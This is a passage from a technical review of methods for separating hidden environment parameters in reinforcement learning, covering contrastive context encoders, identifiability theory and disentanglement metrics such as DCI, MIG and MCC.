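where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the trajectories. The first sum alone would allow every vector to be a copy of the same code. The second sum discourages this, because a vector that duplicates another would make it easy to match the two across episodes.

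The second sum doesn't guarantee that the vectors separate the parameters. InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, so two vectors can share much information even when its value is low. Even independent vectors can mix parameters. If gravity and engine strength independently take integer values from 0 to 15 with equal probability, their sum modulo 16 is independent of engine strength, and the two together determine both parameters. A code with one vector for this modular sum and another for engine strength would satisfy both parts of the objective, but no vector would represent gravity alone.

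Mu and colleagues tested DOMINO on eight simulated control tasks in which two or three parameters changed between episodes, such as the mass of a robot's links, the damping in its joints, and which leg didn't work. They tested on values outside the training range. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, they multiplied mass and damping by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in training, and by 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6 in testing.

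The most informative comparison is with MINO, an otherwise similar method that uses one undivided context. When each method supplied the context for the same standard learning algorithm, DOMINO had a higher average test return on all eight tasks. It averaged 1,034 to MINO's 824 on HalfCheetah, and 5,258 to 4,275 on a slimmed-down humanoid. Results varied a lot across the five random seeds (by ±476 for DOMINO on HalfCheetah), and the gap between the methods was not larger than this variation on any task. The evidence for an advantage is therefore that DOMINO's average was higher on all eight tasks.

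Using several contrastive terms raises the limit on how much information the vectors can capture, even if every vector contains a mixture of parameters. A policy could benefit from that extra information alone, so better returns don't show that the parameters were separated. The direct evidence is a set of plots for two vectors, in which Mu and colleagues varied mass and damping one at a time. In one vector, the codes from different settings formed clearly separate groups when only damping changed, and much more blurred groups when only mass changed. The other vector showed the reverse pattern. The separation looks real, but each plot compares only two values of the parameter and there is no numerical score, so we can't tell how complete it is.

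Users of DOMINO also have to know how many parameters vary, because this sets the number of vectors. Mu and colleagues name this as a limitation. In a task with three varying parameters, they tried one, two, three and four vectors, and every choice gave better returns than T-MCL, an earlier method with a single context vector. A wrong number is therefore tolerable for control, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret the vectors, since two vectors can't represent three parameters separately.

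### Parameters that vary together in training

DOMINO assumes that the parameters vary independently. Training data often break this assumption, for example if a drone carries heavy payloads mostly on hot days. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, for factors visible in camera images. They gave an agent one of two bodies, which differed in lengths or joint positions and so needed different policies. Body A was blue in 95% of episodes and green in the rest, and the colours were reversed for body B.

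Disentanglement should produce a code with one feature for body and one for colour. With these proportions, however, those two features share about 0.71 bits, so a penalty on mutual information counts against the correct code. An alternative code consists of the colour and a flag for whether the body is the usual one for that colour. Its penalty is zero, because the flag is "usual" 95% of the time whatever the colour, and the two features therefore share no information. An agent with this code can pick the right policy in 95% of training episodes from colour alone. If the correlation reverses, relying on colour will lead it to pick the wrong policy in 95% of episodes.

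Dunion and colleagues therefore penalise only the information that features share beyond what the recent past explains. For feature $z^n_t$ and the remaining features $z^{-n}_t$, the target is

$$I\big(z^n_t;\, z^{-n}_t \mid z^n_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}\big) = 0.$$

Two features may be correlated over the whole data set and still meet this condition. The condition includes the action because it affects both features at the next step. But conditioning on the action alone would create a dependence between the features, since the agent chose the action in response to both. For example, if a cart braked while its pole was upright, some other reason for braking becomes more likely. Also conditioning on one feature's past removes this dependence. Strictly, the condition should cover the whole history, but the method uses only the latest step because longer histories made learning slower.

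To apply the penalty, the method takes a real code, keeps one feature, and replaces the others with those from another moment when the kept feature's previous value and the previous action were similar. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real codes from these altered ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which is possible only if the other features add no information about the kept one beyond what its previous value and the previous action provide.

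After training, Dunion and colleagues reversed the link between body and colour and measured returns before any further learning. They compared their method with SVEA, the image-based learning algorithm to which they had added it, and with TED, an earlier disentanglement method that assumes independent features:

| Task | Conditional penalty | TED | SVEA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 746 | 577 | 233 |
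| Walker | 794 | 543 | 461 |
| Finger spin | 940 | 755 | 634 |
| Hopper stand | 826 | 624 | 686 |

The conditional method performed best on every task, and on cartpole it also outperformed a version without the condition. It continued to work as the correlation rose, but performance dropped when the correlation reached 99%. The drop is understandable, because the rare exceptions are the only evidence that body and colour are different things. Training took 67% longer on average.

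The method doesn't carry over directly to hidden parameters. A code for gravity should stay constant during an episode, so its previous value already determines it. No other feature can add information about it, and the conditional mutual information is zero no matter how the code mixes gravity and engine strength. Body and colour also stay fixed during an episode in these tests, so the method's benefit may come largely from separating these fixed features from the moving parts of the image. For hidden parameters, the method would have to condition on something other than the code's past values.

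### Grouping experience by its effects

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a controller needs separate parameters at all. A heavier payload and higher friction both make a robot harder to accelerate, and the controller mainly needs to know how the robot will respond. The paper contrasts its approach with Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which trains a policy on a compressed code of the true parameters and then trains an encoder to reproduce that code from recent experience.

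Their own encoder reads 50 recent steps and outputs a code of only three to five numbers. It trains together with the policy, on the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, a next-state prediction loss and a contrastive loss. For two segments $i$ and $j$ from the same setting, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\lambda)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\lambda)},$$

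averaged over all such pairs in a batch. Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two codes, and the constant $\lambda$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss pulls together all segments that share a setting and spreads the rest out. Similar settings should still end up side by side, because some segments could have come from either and hold the two groups together. The method is semi-supervised: it needs to know which segments share their parameters, but not what the values are.

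Unlike DOMINO, it has a single context vector and no term that keeps the vector's coordinates distinct. It is also subject to the InfoNCE ceiling: with batches of 256 segments, the contrastive term can be used to establish at most about 8 bits of mutual information, while Ant, a four-legged robot, has 36 varying parameters. The context vector has only five coordinates, too few to give each parameter its own, but the method was not meant to describe the setting completely.

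Xu and colleagues tested four simulated robots with randomised masses, joint damping and motor strength, plus ground friction for two of them. The table gives average returns for parameter values inside the training range:

| Robot | Varying parameters | Numbers in the code | Full method | Without contrastive loss | RMA with learned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 | 3 | 3,239 | 2,030 | 1,678 |
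| Walker2d | 14 | 3 | 4,884 | 2,462 | 3,194 |
| HalfCheetah | 23 | 3 | 5,799 | 5,128 | 6,636 |
| Ant | 36 | 5 | 5,184 | 2,888 | 4,108 |

The contrastive loss helped on all four robots. RMA was still better on HalfCheetah, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their loss makes the latent code too smooth for a gait that depends on quick, forceful reactions. They attribute RMA's erratic results on Hopper to moments in flight when the parameters can't be determined from the trajectory. This can't be the main cause, because RMA scored only slightly higher when it received the true parameters (1,800, against 1,678 with the learned encoder).

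Some tests went beyond the training conditions. With joint damping at 0.3 and 2.2 times normal, the method kept returns of about 5,340 on Walker2d, compared with about 4,720 without the contrastive loss. When all parameters shifted slightly every 200 steps on Ant, the method scored 3,462 and RMA scored 623. The method also had the highest return, 952, when one of Walker2d's motors failed mid-episode. But on Ant with a failed motor, it scored 1,003, while a policy trained on varied dynamics without any code scored 1,533.

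Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to a smoother encoder, meaning one with a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how far its output can move for a given change in the trajectories. They prove that the contrastive loss limits this constant and that an upper bound on the agent's regret rises with it, though regret itself need not. Their own comparison suggests that smoothness isn't sufficient and that the arrangement of the codes matters too. Spectral normalisation, a standard way to limit the steepness of each network layer, gave an estimated constant of 3.26, compared with 7.84 for the contrastive loss and 20.77 with neither. Yet the agent trained with spectral normalisation had a return of only 4,677 on Walker2d with damping at 2.2 times normal.

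Xu and colleagues trained an encoder with varying mass and fixed damping, then varied the damping. The encoder arranged the new damping values in order along a smooth curve. They attribute this to mass and damping both resisting motion, which let the encoder place the unfamiliar change on a scale it already had. The transfer failed when the parameters varied in training had a much weaker effect than the new one.

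As with the drone's payload and rotors earlier, this helps with control but not with diagnosis, because an added load and stiffer joints move the code along the same scale. A single parameter can also spread over several coordinates. Changing only the damping moved Ant's codes in three independent directions, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its different effects on balance, turning and leg coordination.

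### How much each method has to be told

The methods differ widely in the knowledge they require during training and in what they separate in return:

| Method | Required knowledge | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Petangoda and colleagues | The dynamics and the goal of each task, by number | Dynamics from goals |
| Perez and colleagues, structured variant | The kinds of factor that vary | Agent, environment and goal |
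| Sontakke and colleagues | No labels, but the agent must be free to experiment | Individual factors, in two classes each |
| Mu and colleagues | The number of parameters, and which trajectories share a setting | Individual parameters, judging by plots |
| Dunion and colleagues | No labels | Features visible in images |
| Xu and colleagues | Which segments share a setting | Settings with different effects |

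If the parameters stay fixed for an episode, any two segments from that episode share a setting. It is harder to identify segments with different settings, because two episodes can share a setting by chance. This happens one time in 25 when DOMINO trains on HalfCheetah with five masses and five damping values. Xu and colleagues draw their parameters from continuous ranges, where exact matches almost never happen by chance, so they deliberately reset some of their parallel simulations to one fixed setting so that every batch contains several matching trajectories. Guo and colleagues' method needs no environment labels and requires less information than either of these methods. Mu and colleagues suggest combining it with DOMINO.

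A simulator allows much stronger supervision because every parameter value is available, so each coordinate could be trained to equal one of them. It would then be clear which coordinate represents gravity or any other parameter, at least if the trajectories reveal that parameter. To get the same labels on a real drone, someone would have to weigh the payload before every flight.

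## When can hidden parameters be told apart at all?

A pendulum driven by a motor at its pivot has hidden parameters that no learning method can recover from its motion. A weight of mass $m$ hangs from a light, rigid rod of length $L$. Gravity is $g$, the motor applies a torque $\tau$, and $\varphi$ is the rod's angle from the downward vertical. Without friction, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\varphi = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\varphi + \frac{\tau}{mL^2}.$$

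A pendulum with $(g, L, m) = (9.81,\ 1,\ 1)$ and another with $(4.905,\ 0.5,\ 4)$, in metres, kilograms and seconds, obey the same equation because both have $g/L = 9.81$ and $mL^2 = 1$. If they start from the same position and velocity, they move identically under any sequence of torques. More generally, multiplying $g$ and $L$ by any positive factor and dividing $m$ by the square of that factor doesn't change the motion.

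A sensor that measures the tension in the rod would distinguish the two. The tension is

$$F = mg\cos\varphi + mL\dot\varphi^2 = mL\left(\frac{g}{L}\cos\varphi + \dot\varphi^2\right).$$

When the pendulum hangs still, the tension is $mg$, which is 9.81 newtons in one case and 19.62 in the other. The second reading is still twice the first when the pendulum moves. The tension gives $mL$, dividing $mL^2$ by $mL$ gives $L$, and the other two parameters follow.

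A parameter is identifiable if no two of its values produce the same probability distribution over everything the agent observes. $g/L$ and $mL^2$ are identifiable from the angle alone, but $g$, $L$ and $m$ are not. The same limitation applies to the pendulum task in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, because the agent observes only the angle and angular velocity. The task models the arm as a uniform rod, which changes only the constants in the equation. A code needs two numbers to predict this pendulum perfectly, and gravity can't be recovered from them.

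### Sensors, actions and training settings

A network can learn to separate hidden parameters only if the sensor readings contain information about each parameter, the actions bring out its effects, and the training settings vary it independently of the others.

"Exciting" a parameter is control engineers' term for making it show in the data. If the motor never runs, $mL^2$ has no effect on the motion. If the pendulum hangs still with the motor off, $g/L$ has none either. Even a busy motor may not be enough. Suppose a controller always applies the torque $\tau = -2\sin\varphi$. The acceleration is then

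$$\ddot\varphi = -\left(\frac{g}{L} + \frac{2}{mL^2}\right)\sin\varphi,$$

and the data determine only the sum in brackets. A pendulum with $g/L = 9.81$ and $mL^2 = 1$ gives 11.81, and so does one with $g/L = 7.81$ and $mL^2 = 0.5$. The two would respond differently to any other controller, but recordings made with this one contain no trace of the difference.

The training settings also matter because they can tie two parameters together. Suppose gravity is normal throughout training and the designer always gives a rod of length $L$ a mass of $m = 1/L$, so that a 1-metre rod has a mass of 1 kilogram and a half-metre rod has a mass of 2 kilograms. Halving the rod then doubles both the pull of gravity, $g/L$, and the response to torque, $1/(mL^2)$. A single number predicts everything in the training data, so the network doesn't need to store two. A half-metre rod with a mass of 4 kilograms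 would have twice the pull of the 1-metre rod but the same response to torque, and training has not prepared the code for that combination.

An engineer who knew the equation could work out both quantities from one well-excited trajectory, whatever the training settings were. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (2024) points out that traditional identifiability analysis usually assumes the form of the equation is known and only its constants are missing. The paper shows that when the equation is unknown too, estimating the parameters becomes a problem of recovering latent variables. This adds a further ambiguity, because nothing determines which function of the parameters each latent variable should be.

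### Why independence is not enough

In the mountain car example, the mixed coordinates $g+e$ and $g-e$ predict as well as gravity and engine strength do separately. Gravity and engine strength are statistically independent when a simulator draws them separately, but Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that requiring the coordinates to be independent doesn't, in general, exclude such mixtures.

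Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every coordinate of $f(z)$ therefore depends on every factor, yet the coordinates are as independent as the original factors.

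Such a function is easy to build. It converts each factor to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching point on a standard bell curve, which gives independent Gaussian variables. It then rotates these variables, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and converts them back. For example, if gravity and engine strength are both uniform between 75% and 125% of normal, a car with gravity at 117% and an average engine has Gaussian scores of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 113% for both. Relabelling every car this way gives two new "parameters" that are independent and uniform over the same range, but each mixes gravity with engine strength.

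In a second world, the relabelled quantities could be the real parameters, with the dynamics converting them back to the original quantities before determining how the car moves. The observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learner that receives only observations can't distinguish them. If its code is disentangled in one world, it is entangled in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, stresses that unlimited data would not help.

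The theorem applies to hidden parameters if one counts a whole trajectory as a single observation. The same limit applies to DOMINO's penalty on shared information, which encourages only independence.

The result covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, and the commentary says some models may naturally settle on the right solution. Uniform parameters offer some hope, because a predictor that receives the relabelled code must undo a complicated curve before using the code. But with Gaussian parameters, the relabelling is a plain rotation, which the network can undo without added difficulty.

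### Extra information that breaks the tie

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of how to recover independent sources from unknown mixtures of them. Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that rule out false relabellings, but some kinds are much less useful for parameters that stay fixed during an episode.

An *auxiliary variable* is an additional observed quantity that the distribution of the factors depends on. Suppose two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent at each of two warehouses. Both have variance 1 at the first warehouse, but at the second $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ still has variance 1. The mixtures $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated at the first warehouse, but their covariance at the second is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$. Only the true factors are independent at both warehouses, so knowing which warehouse each observation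 came from makes it possible to rule out the mixtures.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's own joint and gripper readings as the auxiliary signal for a world model that works from camera images. Under the paper's assumptions, the part of the code aligned with these readings matches the physical state up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a constant shift. The rest is recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function. This result concerns the state; for a hidden parameter, the equivalent signal would be a measurement of that parameter, such as a payload's weight, and the guarantee would still allow linear mixtures.

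*Time structure* helps tell factors apart when they change at different rates. If one source changes slowly and another quickly, a mixture of them changes in a pattern that matches neither. But gravity and engine strength are both constant within an episode, so every mixture of them is too. Any usable time structure would have to come from the order of the episodes, for instance if a drone's motors wear out over months while its payload changes with every flight.

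*Interventions* change one factor and leave the others alone. This is easy in a simulator, where one can run pairs of episodes that differ only in gravity and require that only one coordinate of the code changes. The code made of $g+e$ and $g-e$ fails this test. Training doesn't require the value of gravity, only the information that a single parameter changed. Outside a simulator, replacing a worn battery is the same kind of intervention, provided that nothing else about the machine changes.

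*Sparsity* can help tell factors apart when they affect only some of the observed variables. Mixing two factors makes each coordinate affect every variable that either factor affects, so the true factors have the fewest connections to observed variables.

### Recovering the state up to a rotation

Recent theorems turn some of these ideas into guarantees for world models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when a model that predicts its own encoded observations recovers both the true state and the effect of actions. They assume a Gaussian latent state $z_t$ with independent coordinates of variance 1, which changes linearly:

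$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise. The agent observes $x_t = g(z_t)$, with $g$ an unknown invertible function (not gravity). Training forces the encoded observations to have the same Gaussian distribution as the state, which prevents the encoder from mapping everything to one point.

The guarantee needs two margins to be positive. Let $R$ be the covariance matrix of $Az_t + Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state. Its eigenvalues, all between 0 and 1, tell how much of the variance in each direction is predictable. The condition called spectral separation is

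$$\lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 > 0.$$

The square arises because the predictable share of a nonlinear feature, such as the square of a state variable, is at most $\lambda_{\max}^2$. If the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7, every true direction is more predictable than any nonlinear feature, because $0.7 > 0.64$. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee, because a nonlinear feature of the first direction could have a predictable share of up to 0.81, which is more than the second direction's 0.5.

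The other margin, $\rho$, measures action excitation. It is the smallest variance that the actions still have in any direction of action space once the state is known. If both margins are positive and training reaches the true minimum, the learned code is $Qz_t$ and its predictor computes $Q(Az_t + Ba_t)$, where $Q$ is an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. Without excitation, the predictor can be accurate on recorded data and wrong for every other choice of action. If the policy always chooses $a_t = Kz_t$, for example, the data determine only $A + BK$. This is the matrix form of the pendulum example with the fixed controller.

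Weak excitation is nearly as bad. Zhang, Guan and colleagues consider policies that add exploration noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an action computed from the state. They construct a predictor whose excess error is $1/\sigma^2$ times as large on freely varied actions as on the training data, a factor of 100 when $\sigma = 0.1$. In their experiments on four kinds of nonlinear observation, more varied actions likewise reduced prediction errors for untried actions and improved planning. The error also fell smoothly as the spectral margin passed through zero, so spectral separation is sufficient but apparently not necessary.

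The theorem is about the changing state and does not extend to a parameter that stays fixed, such as gravity. If gravity is counted as one more state variable, its current value predicts its next value perfectly, so $\lambda_{\max}(R) = 1$ and the spectral margin becomes $\lambda_{\min}(R) - 1$, which can't be positive. The extension fails because if gravity is constant, so are its square and its logarithm, and a criterion based on predictability can't distinguish between them.

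Mountain car also violates the other assumptions. Gravity multiplies $\cos(3x)in its equation, so the system isn't linear in position and gravity. The theorem also requires each observation to be an invertible function of all of $z_t$, but a single observation doesn't reveal gravity. The lesson about actions doesn't depend on these details. A simulator can always randomise actions, but in a log of flights by a deterministic autopilot, the state may determine the actions almost completely.

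### From a rotation to individual factors

A rotation still mixes the factors, and if the code is Gaussian, no test on its distribution can detect the rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation by looking at how observations depend on the code. It starts from a representation already known up to a rotation, such as the one provided by LeJEPA, a training method that predicts encoded observations and keeps the code Gaussian. LeJEPA's guarantee of such a representation assumes that successive states have a correlation below 1.

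DSReg uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial x_r / \partial z_i$, which measure how strongly each observed variable $x_r$ responds to each factor $z_i$. A factor's *footprint* is the set of observed variables it affects for at least one setting of the factors. DSReg searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in the Jacobian. If one factor moves only the first sensor and another only the second, the correct code has two nonzero entries, and a 45-degree mixture has four.

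Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest rotation recovers the factors individually, except for their order and sign, under two conditions. The first, Structural Diversity, requires that no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may even contain another, as when overall lighting affects every pixel and an object's position affects only a few. The second requires that, for each sensor, no fixed combination of the derivatives with respect to the factors that affect it is zero in all states. If a sensor responds linearly to two factors, both derivatives are constant, so some combination always cancels. The guarantee therefore relies on sensors responding nonlinearly wherever factors overlap.

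In practice, DSReg estimates the derivatives by local regression and minimises the sum of their absolute values, because the number of zeros is hard to optimise. It can be applied to a trained model without retraining. It recovered individual factors even when footprints were nested or differed in one observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, it found the plane they span but could not separate them within it, as the theory predicts. All these tests used synthetic data or rendered images, and Zheng and colleagues name the lack of tests on a physical robot as the main limitation.

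A rotation may be easier to remove when the hidden parameters are simulated, because designers often draw them from uniform distributions, which, unlike Gaussian ones, do not look the same from every direction. If $g$ and $e$ are independent and uniform over the same range, $g+e$ reaches its maximum only when both are at their maximum, which forces $g-e$ to be zero. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, and ordinary linear ICA can undo the mixing. This works only if the code is already a linear mixture of the parameters, which a neural network does not guarantee.

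### Which parameters have different footprints?

The sparsity idea also applies to fixed parameters if each parameter affects only a few parts of the next state, given the current state and action. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes this approach. Its model encodes an observed trajectory into parameters, then reconstructs the future from those parameters and the initial state. The paper proves that enforcing sparse causal links from parameters to system components disentangles the parameters, provided the graph of links meets a certain criterion. Of the recent results discussed here, this one deals most directly with separating fixed parameters from one another.

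Whether familiar simulators have suitable links depends on the pair of parameters:

| Hidden parameters | What they affect in the next state | Different footprints? |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: gravity and engine strength | Both affect velocity and, through it, position | No |
| Pendulum: $g/L$ and $mL^2$ | Both affect angular velocity and, through it, the angle | No |
| Drone: payload mass and air temperature | Payload mainly affects vertical motion, temperature mainly the battery | Yes |

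The entry for the drone follows Reale and Russell's accuracy ratios. The two simpler systems fail because everything acts through a single force or torque. Yet their parameters are identifiable, as the coasting and valley-floor experiments showed for mountain car. A footprint that adds up influences over all states does not capture this. The theorem in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* covers "local" causal predictors, in which the active links can differ between situations. Mountain car has this local sparsity, provided that the training data contain enough coasting and enough time near the valley floor.

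### Contexts from four time steps

Ada-Diffuser, by Feng and colleagues, considers a latent context $c_t$ that may change during an episode. It proves that four consecutive observations, from $t-2$ to $t+1$, can determine the context's probability distribution up to an invertible function. Each observation $x_t$ includes the action as well as the state.

The proof resembles finding the eigenvectors of a matrix. Past and future observations provide two views of the same context, linked by the transition between $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. Feng and colleagues take the joint distribution of the four observations at two values of $x_{t-1}$ and two of $x_t$, and combine the results so that the unknown influence of the past cancels. What remains is an eigenvalue problem. Each context has its own eigenvalue,

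$$k(c) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, c)\; p(\bar x_t \mid \bar x_{t-1}, c)}{p(\bar x_t \mid x_{t-1}, c)\; p(x_t \mid \bar x_{t-1}, c)},$$

where bars mark the alternative values. If different contexts have different eigenvalues, the solution is unique apart from the names of the contexts. That freedom is the unknown invertible function, which can still mix gravity with engine strength.

The theorem assumes that the process has no memory beyond the current observation and context, that different contexts lead to distinguishable futures, and that $k$ is positive, bounded and different for each context. Feng and colleagues state that the theory also covers hidden-parameter MDPs. These assumptions do not require the context to change over time, so a constant context does not pose the problem it posed for the controlled-world-model theorem.

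Two other conditions are harder to meet in common simulators. One is that the next observation must distinguish all contexts even when the current state and action are fixed. In the pendulum, one transition yields only the value of $-(g/L)\sin\varphi + \tau/(mL^2)$, and many pairs of $g/L$ and $mL^2$ give the same value. The condition therefore fails unless the next action reveals the context, as it might if an expert who knew the setting chose it. Feng and colleagues also sketch an extension to longer blocks, for effects that take several steps to appear. These could help here because transitions with different torques give different combinations of $g/L$ and $mL^2$.

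The other difficulty is that the transitions must be noisy. For $k$ to exist, all four probability densities must be positive and finite, so both next states must be possible from both starting points. In mountain car, Gymnasium's pendulum and the usual robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, the present state, the action and the parameters determine the next state exactly, so its distribution is a spike with no finite density.

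Feng and colleagues tested the assumption on MuJoCo's Cheetah with a changing wind. The distributions of $k$ separated clearly when the wind varied between 0 and 10, but overlapped heavily when it varied only between 4.8 and 5.2. However, Feng and colleagues computed $k$ from a fitted probabilistic model, which predicts a range of outcomes even if the simulator produces only one. The test therefore can't show that the simulator itself has the densities the theorem requires.

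A missing guarantee does not make the parameters hard to recover. Without noise, two pendulum transitions give two linear equations in $g/L$ and $1/(mL^2)$, and anyone who knows the form of the equation can solve them exactly as long as

$$\tau_1 \sin\varphi_2 \neq \tau_2 \sin\varphi_1.$$

With the controller $\tau = -2\sin\varphi$, the two sides are equal at every pair of moments, so even a noiseless recording is not enough to tell the two parameters apart.

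## How is a learned representation tested for disentanglement?

An agent can earn good returns without separating the environment's hidden parameters in its latent code, so researchers also test the code itself, usually in simulators, where they know the true parameter values. Some tests check whether a parameter such as gravity can be read out of the code, others whether it has its own coordinate, and others whether the model's predictions depend on it as the real dynamics do. A parameter can be easy to read out without having its own coordinate, and one that has its own coordinate may still have no effect on the predictions.

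### Reading a parameter out of the code

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict a known quantity from a latent code, while the network that produces the code stays frozen. Researchers fit the probe on some episodes and score it on others, usually by the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2}{\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^2},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true value in test case $i$, $\hat\theta_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar\theta$ is the average true value. A score of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Negative scores are possible and mean that it does worse.

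A linear probe estimates the parameter as a weighted sum of the code's coordinates. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a random forest (an average over many decision trees), can also recover parameters stored in a more complicated form. However, it may compute the parameter itself when the network has not. Suppose the code for mountain car stores only the last transition: the position, the old velocity, the action and the new velocity. These four numbers determine gravity through the equation for $g$, so a flexible probe with enough training data can score close to 1 even though the network has not computed gravity. A linear probe can't divide by $\cos(3x)$, so it will usually score much lower. A high linear score is therefore better evidence than a high nonlinear score that the network has computed gravity, but a low linear score doesn't show that the information is missing.

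Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turn this problem into a measurement. They train a series of probes with increasing capacity, for example random forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot each probe's loss against its capacity. Their *explicitness* score is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{area between the curve and its lowest loss}}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^b-\ell^*)},$$

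where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the loss of a baseline guess and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. $E$ is 1 if the weakest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows.

The size of the code also affects explicitness. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on images that vary in seven known factors. A code of 10 numbers and a code of 500 contained almost the same information about the factors (0.99 and 1.0 on a scale where 1 is best), but explicitness was 0.72 for the small code and 0.93 for the large one. A linear probe has more weights to adjust with a larger code, so a fair comparison between methods should include the size of each code.

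Probes for hidden parameters should also be tested on episodes that weren't used to train them. If steps from the same episode appear in both the training and test data, a flexible probe can recognise the episode by incidental details and output the gravity it memorised for that episode. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, avoid this leakage by assigning whole episodes to either training or testing. They also compare each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 30 labelled trajectories, as in Reale and Russell's nearest-neighbour test, a flexible probe would have only 30 independent examples of the parameter, however long the episodes are.

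### Giving each parameter its own coordinate

Suppose a code contains $g+e$ and $g-e$, where $g$ is gravity and $e$ is another environment parameter. A linear probe can recover $g$ by adding the two coordinates and halving the result, so its $R^2$ is 1, the same as for a code that stores $g$ and $e$ separately. To test whether the parameters have separate coordinates, we need a score that falls when a coordinate mixes them.

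*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each parameter $\theta_j$, one finds the coordinate that shares the most information with it and the coordinate that shares the second most. With $K$ parameters,

$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};\theta_j) - I(z_{\text{second}};\theta_j)}{H(\theta_j)}.$$

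Here $I$ is mutual information, and $H(\theta_j)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the parameter, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If gravity and engine strength are independent and each have 16 equally likely values, the code $(g, e)$ scores 1. The code $(g+e,\ g-e)$ scores 0 because its two coordinates are equally informative about gravity and equally informative about engine strength.

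The *DCI* scores instead use a probe that learns to predict every parameter from the code. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate $z_i$ for the probe's prediction of parameter $\theta_j$, scaled so that the importances for each parameter add up to 1. In Eastwood and colleagues' version, the scores are as follows.

*Disentanglement* (D) is high if each coordinate serves only one parameter. For coordinate $i$, one converts its importances into shares $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$ and computes

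$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

The overall score is the average of the $D_i$, with more weight on coordinates that contribute more. *Completeness* (C) is high if the probe predicts each parameter from only one coordinate. It is calculated in the same way from the importances for a given parameter, with the logarithm taken to base $L$, the number of coordinates. *Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the probe's average prediction loss.

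Suppose two coordinates have importances $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for gravity and engine strength. For each coordinate,

$$D_i = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53.$$

Completeness is also 0.53, because the table of importances is symmetric. If the code is rotated until each coordinate depends equally on both parameters, every importance is 0.5 and both scores are 0, although a linear probe can still recover both parameters perfectly.

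The scale is less intuitive than it looks. If the parameters are independent with equal variance and importance is the absolute size of a linear probe's weights, importances of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a rotation of just 6.3 degrees. Another common score, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), hardly changes under such a rotation. It pairs each parameter with a different coordinate so as to make the average absolute correlation as high as possible:

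| Rotation of a perfectly separated code | Linear $R^2$ | MCC | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.3° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

An MCC of 0.71 is the lowest score that any rotation can produce here, although it may look respectable. D also depends on how importance is measured. The code rotated by 6.3 degrees scores 0.53 with absolute weights but about 0.90 with squared weights.

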